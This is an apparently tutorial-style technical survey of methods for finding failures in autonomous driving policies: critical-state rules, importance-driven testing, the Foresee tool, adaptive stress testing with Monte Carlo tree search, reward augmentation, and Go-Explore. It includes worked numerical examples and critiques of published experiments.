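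The threshold has no natural value. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), a paper on testing whether a robot's aims match a person's, notes that $t = 0$ makes every state critical, that a large $t$ makes none critical, and that the scale of rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes each gap ten times as large, so a threshold that suits one policy may be useless for another. Flagging a fixed share of states, such as the 1% with the largest gaps, avoids the scale problem but doesn't make the flagged states equally dangerous across policies.

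A more serious problem is that the estimates come from the policy's own training, so they may be wrong exactly where the policy is weak. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical. The value-gap rule would not flag the red light, so an evaluator relying on it would never branch there. Likewise, a critic trained on the rewards that Sisask and colleagues used would predict no loss of reward from swerving around a stop line.

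People also find missing states hard to notice. In one of Huang and colleagues' studies, 72 participants judged policies for the video game Pong. Participants who saw a policy make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less than those who saw only correct moves. Leaving a critical state out of the display had no significant effect on trust. An evaluator reading a list of branch points may likewise overlook omissions.

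### Values that fall over time

Wei and colleagues use a policy's estimates differently. They look at how the critic's estimate changes over the seconds before a failure instead of comparing actions at one moment. Let $V_{\max}$ be the highest estimate in that period and $V_f$ the estimate at the failure. They restart from the latest saved state whose estimate is at least

$$V_{\text{thr}} = V_{\max} - \rho\,(V_{\max} - V_f),$$

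with $\rho = 0.5$, which puts the threshold halfway between the two. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to −0.4, for example, the retry would start from the last saved state with an estimate of 0.2 or more. Their program saves a state every half second and considers those from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure.

They tested this rule during training by comparing how well the retrained policies drove on a benchmark scored out of 100. Further self-play without retries gave 58.7. Restarting a fixed 1, 3 or 5 seconds before each failure gave 62.8, 65.2 and 64.6, and letting the critic choose the restart point gave 66.6. Restarting three seconds before each failure therefore achieved about four fifths of the critic's gain over further self-play. The comparison doesn't show which rule would find more failures in a test. Both rules also work back from a failure, so they can rarely be used on a policy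 that fails once in 10,000 episodes.

### Learning danger from human labels

Du and Driggs-Campbell relied on human observers rather than the policy to assess danger. They tested a highway policy trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. Training rewarded it for driving fast without colliding. The simulated road had three lanes and 40 other vehicles, and every vehicle chose among five actions: change lanes left, change lanes right, accelerate, brake, or do nothing.

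A search program controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and looked for sequences of actions that ended in a collision. Each vehicle had five possible actions, which gave 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations at each step. The search was a form of adaptive stress testing, which normally favours likely disturbances. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probability model for these joint actions, so they based the search's reward on danger instead. The collisions it found may therefore depend on very unlikely traffic.

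People labelled states from random runs and earlier searches as dangerous or not, and these labels were used to train a classifier. Each state consisted of the actions of the tested car and its eight neighbours, and the tested car's observation of the positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles. The classifier was a *Bayesian neural network*, whose output varies between passes over the same input. Repeated passes give a mean danger score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that indicates how uncertain the score is.

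Du and Driggs-Campbell compared three rewards for the search. All three gave 0 for a collision and minus infinity if time ran out without one. They differed in what the search received at each step before that:

- a distance measure $h$, based on the gap to the nearest car ahead in the same lane;
- the value gap, computed from the tested policy's own action values;
- a mixture of the human-trained score and the distance measure, $(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$, where $\beta$ brings the two to a similar size.

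The mixture shifts weight to the distance measure when the classifier is uncertain, but only slightly. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed about a quarter, so the classifier always keeps at least about three quarters of the weight.

They judged the resulting collisions with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses in traffic. For each run that ended in a collision, they computed the share of states that the formulas classed as unsafe. The value gap raised this share only slightly compared with the distance measure. The human-trained reward raised it in both starting configurations they tried, and in one of them the median rose from 21% to 32%. This improvement is more convincing because the formulas also depend on the gap ahead, which should have favoured the distance measure. Human labels showed an increase too, but this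 is weaker evidence because the search was optimising for those labels.

Every run in the comparison ended in a collision, so the rise in the median from 21% to 32% measures how unsafe the failures were, not how many the search found. A longer stretch of unsafe driving before a crash may help an engineer see what the policy does wrong, but Du and Driggs-Campbell did not test whether taking snapshots at the states their classifier flags would lead to more failures. They also studied only one policy in one simple simulator.

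### Ranking states with a model of the environment

*Importance-driven testing* relies on neither the policy's estimates nor human labels. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, start from a complete model of the environment, which lists every state and the probability of each outcome of each action. From the model, they compute $e(s,a)$, the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the policy will choose perfectly in every state not yet tested. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst action:

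$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_a e(s,a) - \min_a e(s,a).$$

The program queries the policy for its action in each of the highest-ranked states, fixes those actions in the model, and recomputes the probabilities and ranks. Suppose that braking in the cut-in keeps the probability of staying safe at 0.99 and not braking lowers it to 0.20. The state's rank is the difference, 0.79, so the program tests it early. If the policy doesn't brake, the best probability still achievable from that state drops to 0.20. One step earlier, the policy could have moved to an empty lane. The rank of that earlier state was close to zero when both options seemed safe, but it rises to about 0.79 once one option leads to a mistake the policy is known to make. The search therefore works backwards from a failure to the last decision that could have prevented it.

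A second, pessimistic estimate assumes the worst action in every untested state. If this estimate meets the required safety level, the policy is safe from the state being evaluated, whatever it does in the untested ones. If the optimistic estimate falls below that level, the policy is unsafe from there. The program therefore also classes states where a crash is unavoidable as unsafe, even though their rank is zero.

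In a small grid world with 196 states, where a DQN policy had to avoid slipping into lava, the method classified every state as safe or unsafe with 33 queries, while random ordering required querying almost all the states. For a drone-control policy in strong wind, with 25,517 modelled states, the method found 775 from which the policy behaved unsafely although safe behaviour was possible.

The guarantees hold only if the model is finite and correct and the policy is deterministic. Pranger and colleagues did not test the method in traffic, where a complete model would be enormous. The observation in Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway test consists of 20 numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10²⁰ states. A traffic model would also need the probability of every reaction by other drivers. If those probabilities are wrong, the proof still holds for the model but may fail in the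 simulator.

For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it no longer guaranteed that every state declared safe was safe. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random will miss it 80% of the time, and the whole group will be declared safe.

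### Foresee: searching around near misses

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2024) presents Foresee, a tool that needs no such model. It searches a drive that ended without a failure for moments when a small change might have caused one. The researchers tested Foresee on InterFuser, a neural driving system that uses cameras and laser scanning and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

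Foresee first picks vehicles that came within 10 m of the tested car and pedestrians who came within 50 m. It then checks which of them crossed the tested car's path. For the others, it adds small random errors to the car's recorded speed and turning rate, and checks whether any of the altered paths passes within 2 m of the other road user. Finally, it ranks the road users, with pedestrians who crossed close to the car at the top and vehicles that stayed clear at the bottom.

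For each high-ranking moment, Foresee rebuilds the scene as it was 3 or 5 seconds earlier and runs four altered continuations. It might replace a bicycle with a car, which is faster, or give the nearest vehicle a random steering angle. Foresee saves only each vehicle's location, direction and model, so the rebuilt scene is incomplete. A random steering angle can also turn the nearest vehicle straight into the tested car, and such a collision is weak evidence against the policy.

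The experiment used 103 CARLA routes that InterFuser had completed without an infraction. With up to four moments per route and ten-second continuations, Foresee found an average of about 94 collisions over three repetitions. Choosing the moments at random found 33, and choosing them with a tool that flags unusual camera images found 65.

Naziri and colleagues also branched at every second of every route and found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours, or about four times as many per hour. Ten-second clips that start one second apart overlap heavily, so the same near miss can appear in up to ten of them and be counted as a collision several times. The 40% therefore doesn't measure the share of distinct failures that Foresee found.

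Foresee's ranking of moments seems to help less than its selection of them. With one moment per route, it found 24 collisions from 88 moments (27%). Adding a second moment per route found 33 more from 86 moments (38%), and going from two to four added about 37 from 100. The lower-ranked moments thus produced more collisions per moment than the top-ranked ones. Foresee separates near misses from ordinary driving well, but an evaluator should be wary of branching only from its top-ranked moment.

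### Failures without a dangerous moment

All these rules except the fixed interval depend on a moment that stands out, and some failures don't have one. Before retraining, the self-play policy that Wei and colleagues worked on timed out in 23.1% of runs on their more interactive test set and caused a collision in 3.8%. In many of the timeouts, the car kept yielding or waiting until time ran out. Waiting another tenth of a second makes almost no difference to the outcome, so the value gap stays small at every step. There may also be no vehicle closing in, and a person labelling the states one by one would probably call them all safe.

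A slow drift out of the lane is similar. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has a heading error of 0.2 degrees and 80 cm between its side and the lane line. It drifts 7 cm per second and crosses the line after about 11 seconds. For most of that time, one small steering correction would fix the error, so no single decision looks important. Foresee would miss the drift on an empty road because it searches only for other road users.

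Branching at fixed intervals can start a continuation in the middle of such a drift, but the continuation may be too short to show the car leaving its lane. A ten-second continuation that begins when the drift does ends with the car still 10 cm inside its lane, so the evaluator records a pass. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for branch points at regular or random times and running some of those continuations to the end of the episode.

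## How does adaptive stress testing decide where to branch?

*Adaptive stress testing* chooses branch points based on how earlier continuations turned out, whereas the rules described so far assess a moment before any simulation branches from it. At each time step, a second agent, the adversary, picks a disturbance and the policy under test responds. The adversary tries to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the policy fail.

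Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write this goal as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T \in E,$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in state $s_t$ under the reference distribution, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The probability matters because some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. An adversary that cared only about collisions could settle for that one, and nobody would learn anything about the policy.

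### The reward, term by term

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas this goal contains a product and a condition. Lee and colleagues connect the two with the following reward for the adversary:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure. The *miss distance* $d$ measures how close a safe run came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between the two cars. An evaluator without such a measure can use a large fixed penalty instead, but the adversary then receives the same penalty for a near miss as for an uneventful drive.

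The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so log(0.1 × 0.3) = log 0.1 + log 0.3. The rewards in a run that ends in failure therefore add up to $R_E$ plus the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of disturbances. Since $R_E$ is the same for every failure, the failure with the highest score is also the most likely one. This holds only if the discount factor is exactly 1. With a lower value, unlikely disturbances would lower the score less the later they came.

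The bonus $R_E$ also has to be large enough for a collision to score higher than a safe run. Suppose a collision needs disturbances with a combined probability of one in a million, whose logarithm is −13.8. A safe run with ordinary disturbances (a total log-probability of −1, say) and a miss distance of 3 m scores −4. With $R_E$ at 0, the collision scores only −13.8, but raising $R_E$ to 100 brings its score to 86.2.

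### Monte Carlo tree search

The adversary can learn its choices with several algorithms. Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. The root is the start of the episode, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that follows. Every run has four stages:

1. *Selection.* From the root, the program follows disturbances already in the tree. At node $s$, it takes the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of
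$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$
Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward from that point on in earlier runs that took $x$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the program took $x$ there.
2. *Expansion.* When the path reaches a situation outside the tree, the program adds a node for it.
3. *Rollout.* From the new node, the program draws disturbances at random from the reference distribution until the episode ends.
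4. *Update.* The program adds up the rewards and corrects the averages and counts along the path.

The square-root term is a bonus for disturbances that the program has rarely tried. A disturbance's bonus shrinks each time the program tries that disturbance and grows slowly while the program tries others. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average.

Disturbances such as braking force are continuous, so a program could try a new one on every visit to a node and never return to any of them. Lee and colleagues prevented this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than $0.5\,N(s)^{0.85}$ branches, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. This allows 4 branches after 10 visits and about 25 after 100. The program also stores the best complete run separately, because the best failure often occurs during a rollout, which the tree doesn't record.

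### Two steps by hand

Suppose the adversary makes two choices in the cut-in. The other car merges gently (probability 0.9) or sharply (0.1), and then either holds its speed or brakes hard. Hard braking has a probability of 0.02 after a gentle merge and 0.3 after a sharp one. With $R_E$ = 10 and the miss distance in metres, the four possible runs score as follows:

| Merge | Then | Probability | Outcome | Score |
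|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Holds speed | 0.882 | Misses by 5 m | −5.13 |
| Gentle | Brakes hard | 0.018 | Collision | 5.98 |
| Sharp | Holds speed | 0.070 | Misses by 1 m | −3.66 |
| Sharp | Brakes hard | 0.030 | Collision | 6.49 |

The most likely failure begins with the less likely merge, so an adversary that always took the more likely first step could find only the other, less likely collision.

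Let $c$ be 10. The program first tries a gentle merge, and the rollout happens to draw a car that holds its speed, for a score of −5.13. It then tries a sharp merge, and the car again holds its speed, for a score of −3.66. Both branches now have one visit and the same bonus, so in the third run the program follows the sharp merge, which has the higher score. It tries hard braking, and the run scores 6.49. The average for the sharp merge rises to 1.42.

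Before the fourth run, the selection rule gives

$$\text{gentle: } -5.13 + 10\sqrt{\tfrac{\log 3}{1}} = 5.35, \qquad \text{sharp: } 1.42 + 10\sqrt{\tfrac{\log 3}{2}} = 8.83,$$

so the program branches after the sharp merge again. With $c$ = 30 the values would be 26.3 and 23.7, and the program would go back to the gentle merge, where it could discover the second collision. A good value for $c$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Lee and colleagues used 100.

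### Searching over random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, which is aircraft software rather than a driving policy. It issues climb and descend instructions to pilots when two aircraft come too close. The researchers had only a compiled version, which did not let them read or restore its state.

The solution was to let the adversary pick a random seed at each step instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the reference distribution and returns its probability density. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, a list of seeds can identify a state. For example, [417, 88] identifies the state reached by using seed 417 and then seed 88. To branch from there, the program restarts the simulation, replays both seeds and supplies a new third one. This is branching by replay, which takes extra computation. A search of 2,000 runs with up to 50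 steps each simulates up to 100,000 steps.

The program also can't make a promising disturbance slightly stronger or weaker by changing its seed, because seeds 417 and 418 produce disturbances no more alike than any other two seeds do. If the policy chooses its actions at random, as Gigaflow's network can, and uses the same random number generator as the disturbances, the seeds select its actions too. The adversary can then pick the policy's unluckiest actions without penalty, unless the evaluator adds the log probabilities of those actions to the reward.

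In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain sampling found none in the same computing time. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages between pairs of aircraft led the software to instruct all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of that problem, which suggests that the search can find faults that matter. Where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

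A variant of the method compares two versions of a system by running both with the same seeds and rewarding the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. For each of 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths. Among these 27,000 paths, they found 28 in which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor avoided one. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which the predecessor had a near collision and ACAS X avoided one. Engineers could use the same method after retraining a driving policy to look for crashes that the old version would have avoided.

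### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) took the method from aircraft to cars. The test car approaches a crossing at about 11 m/s on an otherwise empty road. A modified Intelligent Driver Model controls it, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The controller stops for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignores anyone still on the pavement. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

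The experiments covered three scenarios: one pedestrian starting 2 m from the middle of the nearer lane, one starting 4 m from it, and two walking towards each other from opposite sides. At every step, the adversary chose six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. All six had a bell curve centred on zero as their reference distribution, so an average pedestrian walks straight on and an average measurement is correct.

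Koren and colleagues compared tree search over seeds with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car as input and outputs a distribution over disturbances. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely failure, as measured by the reward.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Deep RL: simulator steps | Deep RL: score |
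|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues state that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average step count of a single tree search by 100, to account for the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result, and they don't describe doing the same for deep reinforcement learning. A single tree search in the second scenario found a collision in about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. That scenario is easy because the pedestrian only has to keep walking, so random draws soon produce a crash. Training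 a network is more useful when a crash requires a long series of coordinated disturbances.

Deep reinforcement learning also found a better-scoring failure than tree search in all three scenarios. Its network sets each disturbance separately and can keep the sensor errors close to zero. Tree search uses a seed that generates all the disturbances at once, which always leaves some sensor error at every step. The same seed sets both pedestrians' movements, so the program can't keep one pedestrian's useful movement while reducing the other's. When the researchers rescored the tree-search failures as if the sensors had been perfect, the scores improved to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than those from deep reinforcement learning.

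These scores aren't true log probabilities, however. Koren and colleagues penalized each disturbance by $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is its distance from the average in standard deviations. For a bell curve, the log probability falls by $M^2/2$. A hundred small disturbances of $M$ = 0.1 get a total penalty of 9.5 under their formula, but it should be only 0.5. A single large disturbance of $M$ = 10 gets a penalty of 2.4, but it should be 50. The formula therefore penalizes the faint, constant noise of tree search too heavily and a pedestrian's sudden leap in front of the car much too lightly, so the best-scoring crash isn't necessarily the most likely one.

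In the second scenario the car was to blame, and Koren and colleagues suggest fixing this by making it watch for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned and walked into the car.

### Repeated and unavoidable crashes

Crashes of that last kind give an engineer nothing to fix. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) argue that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly.

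Both tendencies follow from the goal. A good policy seldom makes mistakes, so the likeliest crash may well be someone else's fault. Once the adversary has found one crash, slight variations on it score almost as well, so it gains little by searching elsewhere. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports the same weakness in optimisation-based searches generally. It proposes training a generative model to sample from the whole range of failures.

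Corso and colleagues kept the method and changed the reward in two ways, testing each change separately. Both tests again used the crossing and the Intelligent Driver Model.

Their first change concerns blame. Using the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, they computed the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly to a dangerous situation. A crash counted as a failure only if this share exceeded a threshold. For safe runs, the share also replaced the miss distance, to steer the adversary towards bad driving. (The printed formula subtracts the share, which would do the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

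They trained an adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from it. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most crashes. In a typical one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the new reward, the car drove improperly in every recorded crash, but only because blameless crashes no longer counted. In most of these crashes, it drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time. The adversary could still cause crashes under the stricter definition, which is the more informative finding. In one of them, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it, a fault that engineers can work on.

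The second change rewards variety. When the adversary causes a failure, it receives a bonus proportional to the average distance between the new trajectory and failures it has already found. To measure that distance, the program cuts both trajectories into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. Corso and colleagues tried this with tree search on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within 0.5 m counted as a failure. Each search returned 25 failures:

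| Kind of failure | Original reward | With variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed. Still, 15 of the 25 failures were of the old kind, because a pedestrian can approach a stopped car along many different paths. Distance between paths is therefore only a rough measure of whether failures have different causes. If the reward uses true log probabilities, a bonus of 5 points can also rank a failure above another that is 148 times as likely ($e^5 \approx 148$). The resulting list is more varied, but its top entry is not necessarily the most likely failure.

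Researchers have since changed the reward or the search in other ways. Du and Driggs-Campbell used critical states labelled by humans, and they are the only ones in this group who tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes work that combines tree search with learning in a version of Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising earlier states. Finding varied and plausible failures remains an open problem in driving tests. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, is designed to find many failure modes that are diverse and behaviourally plausible, but its evaluation in a detailed simulator such as CARLA is still future work.

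### Why the most likely failure doesn't give the failure rate

In the two-step example, the most likely failure has a probability of 0.030, but the policy fails with probability 0.030 + 0.018 = 0.048. The difference is small because only two routes lead to a collision. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to each failure separately, and the total also depends on how many failures there are. If the most likely crash has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 others are each half as likely, the total is about 1 in 400.

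Comparing two policies by their most likely failure can be misleading. Suppose policy A has a single route to a crash, with probability 1 in 100,000, and policy B has a thousand routes, each with probability 1 in a million. B's most likely failure is ten times rarer than A's, yet B crashes a hundred times as often. Retraining could turn a policy like A into one like B if it removed the one likely failure and created many unlikely ones.

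With continuous disturbances, the value reported for the most likely failure is a probability density rather than a probability, so it depends on the units. One of the aircraft failures had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Lee and colleagues use such values only to compare how likely different encounters are. If the disturbance is one acceleration per step, measuring it in cm/s² instead of m/s² divides the density by 100 at every step, or by 10¹⁰⁰ over 50 steps. Changing the units can even change which of two failures has the higher density if one takes more steps than the other, so an evaluator should fix the units and be careful when comparing runs of different lengths.

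The share of searches that end in a failure doesn't measure the probability of failure either. The aircraft search found a near collision in 18% of its encounters. In about six million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower. Most of that gap comes from the adversary, which uses 2,000 runs per encounter to search for disturbances that lead to a near collision.

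*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) presents a method for estimating the whole distribution over failures, rather than finding only the most likely one. The method estimates the probability of an eventual failure from each state and uses those estimates to work out how likely each path to failure is relative to the others.

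## What is gained by returning to states saved earlier?

In adaptive stress testing, part of the adversary's reward depends on the miss distance, which measures how close it is to causing a crash. For some systems, nobody knows how to write such a measure. The rest of the reward favours ordinary disturbances, which a good policy handles easily, so without the measure the adversary may produce only ordinary traffic and never find a crash. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, addressed this problem by saving states from earlier runs and starting new runs from them.

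Researchers adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) had developed for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards.

### Go-Explore step by step

Go-Explore sorts states into *cells*, which are groups of similar states that it treats as one. In driving, one cell might contain every state in which the gap to the car ahead is 8 to 10 m and the closing speed is 4 to 6 m/s. The program keeps an *archive* with one entry for each cell it has visited. The entry holds a snapshot, the sequence of actions that led there, and the score and length of that sequence. At first the archive contains only the starting state. The program then repeats four steps:

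1. *Choose a cell.* The program draws a cell at random from the archive, favouring cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
2. *Return to it.* The program restores the snapshot, or replays the stored actions if the simulator is deterministic. In the video games, restoring cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.
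3. *Explore from there.* The program takes random actions for 100 steps. It repeats the previous action 95% of the time, so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. *Update the archive.* The program adds every new cell it reached. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

When an evaluator uses Go-Explore to test a driving policy, Go-Explore's actions are the disturbances, and the policy drives as usual.

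Suppose a crash requires three stages: another car pulls alongside, merges close ahead, and then brakes hard. If random disturbances produce each stage once in 100 attempts, only about one run in a million from the start gets through all three. With an archive, the program can start from the latest stage it has reached, so it needs about 100 attempts per stage, or 300 in total, if it always picks the right cell. It doesn't know which cell that is, but even if only one attempt in 20 starts there, about 6,000 attempts are enough on average. The program needs no signal of danger along the way, as long as the three stages fall into different cells.

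*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can lose progress. In *detachment*, the agent stops visiting a promising area and forgets how to get back. In *derailment*, the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course before it returns. If the way back takes 50 precise steps and the agent has a 5% chance of acting at random at each one, it gets through without a random action only 8% of the time. Go-Explore avoids derailment by adding randomness only after it has returned.

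Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. Go-Explore found a way to put the object on each of the four shelves within 20 million frames, while a standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion.

### A crossing without a distance reward

Koren and Kochenderfer reused the pedestrian crossing and the kinds of disturbance from the earlier stress tests. They again tested the Intelligent Driver Model instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They compared Go-Explore with tree search and deep reinforcement learning, giving each method 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

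| Scenario | Distance reward | Pedestrian's distance from the middle of the car's lane | Time steps | Methods that found a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | All three |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | Tree search, Go-Explore |
| Hard | No | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | Go-Explore |

In the easy scenario, a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit. Deep reinforcement learning found the best-scoring crash there, and Go-Explore found the worst-scoring one. In the medium scenario, tree search found a better-scoring crash than Go-Explore. Go-Explore had the advantage only in the hard scenario, where the other two methods found no crash.

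The hard scenario lasts five seconds, like the medium one, but the adversary makes twice as many choices. Random accelerations also tend to cancel out more when each lasts half as long, so a random run probably strays less from an ordinary walk across the road.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance reward. Koren and Kochenderfer removed that reward between the easy and medium scenarios, but they also moved the pedestrian 2 m further back. Either change could have made deep reinforcement learning fail. A method that finds nothing in 100 iterations might also succeed with more.

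### How the cells decide what the search can find

Koren and Kochenderfer treated the simulator as a black box, so they couldn't build cells from its state. They defined a cell by the time step and the rounded value of the latest disturbance, and they returned to a cell by replaying all the disturbances that had led to it.

This definition ignores where the car and the pedestrian are. At step 30, the pedestrian might be about to walk in front of the car in one run and still be at the kerb in another. If the latest disturbance is the same in both runs, they share a cell, and the archive keeps only the run with the higher score. Before a crash, that score depends only on how ordinary the disturbances were, so the program may discard the run in which the pedestrian was about to be hit. The search still found crashes in a five-second scene with one pedestrian, but discarding such runs could matter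 more in a crowded scene with many ways to fail.

An evaluator who can read the simulator's state has to decide which variables define the cells. In the earlier example of slow drift, the car moves 7 cm sideways per second. If the cells record only the gap and the closing speed, the car never enters a new cell on an empty road, and the archive saves none of its progress towards the lane line. If the cells also divide the lane into strips 20 cm wide, the car enters a new cell about every three seconds, and the program can continue from each one. To choose the cells, the evaluator therefore still has to guess how the policy might fail, even though the reward no longer depends on such a guess.

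The size of the cells matters too. If every state has its own cell, the archive fills up with near-duplicates. If all states share one cell, the program has nothing new to save. For video games, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each image to a few coarse grey pixels and let the program adjust the coarseness as it went. It scored each candidate setting by

$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells that a sample of recent images would occupy, $T$ is the target number, and $H$ measures how evenly the images are spread over the cells, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. A setting that hits the target with an even spread scores 1. One that produces four times too many cells scores at most 0.5.

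In Montezuma's Revenge, the final policies averaged about 44,000 points when the cells were based on shrunken images, and 1.7 million when they were based on the player's position, room, level and keys. Part of that gain came from a better rule for choosing cells, which the added information made possible.

### Why visit counts are not frequencies

The archive records how often the program has seen each cell, and it is tempting to read these counts as frequencies in traffic. The selection rule makes that reading wrong. In the version that Ecoffet and colleagues used for the shrunken images and the robot arm, a cell's chance of selection is proportional to

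$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C+1}},$$

where $C$ is the number of explorations in which the program has seen the cell. Suppose it has seen ordinary car-following in 9,999 explorations and a close cut-in in 24. The weights are 0.01 and 0.2, so the program is 20 times as likely to start its next exploration from the cut-in. Each such start adds to the counts of the cut-in's neighbours and of whatever follows it.

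Two other steps distort the counts. Koren and Kochenderfer's program drew its exploratory disturbances uniformly, so violent accelerations came up as often as gentle ones, which they don't under the reference distribution. When the program replaced an archive entry, it also dropped the old route and that route's share of the probability, as merging did in Minnerup and Knoll's parking test.

The number of attempts before a crash is also a poor guide to how likely the crash is. In the three-stage example, the program finds a one-in-a-million crash after a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar effect with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. The robot gets across by saving its state after every lucky gap in the traffic, although no policy could cross there reliably.

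The evaluator can still replay the stored disturbances to reproduce the crash, and can compute how likely that one sequence is under the reference distribution.

### The backward algorithm

Go-Explore's search produces a list of actions that works once, in one exact situation. To turn such a list into a policy that can cope with variation, Ecoffet and colleagues used the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen had introduced in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). It trains an agent on a recorded success, beginning near the end:

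1. Start the agent close to the end of the recording, and train it until it succeeds in a set share of its attempts.
2. Move the starting point a few steps earlier and train again.
3. Continue until the agent succeeds from the beginning of the recording.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first starts right in front of a key and only has to jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, and later still in front of a skull that it must jump over first. At each stage it has to learn only the newly added stretch.

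The method is not always reliable. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded in only 40% of their attempts when they used one recording, but in all five attempts when they used ten at once.

In stress testing, the agent is the adversary and the recorded success is a known crash. For the cut-in, the adversary might start just after the merge and learn to brake the other car hard enough to cause the collision. It would then start before the merge and learn the merge too. The adversary doesn't have to copy the recording, so it can leave out disturbances that weren't necessary for the crash, which makes the crash more likely under the reference distribution.

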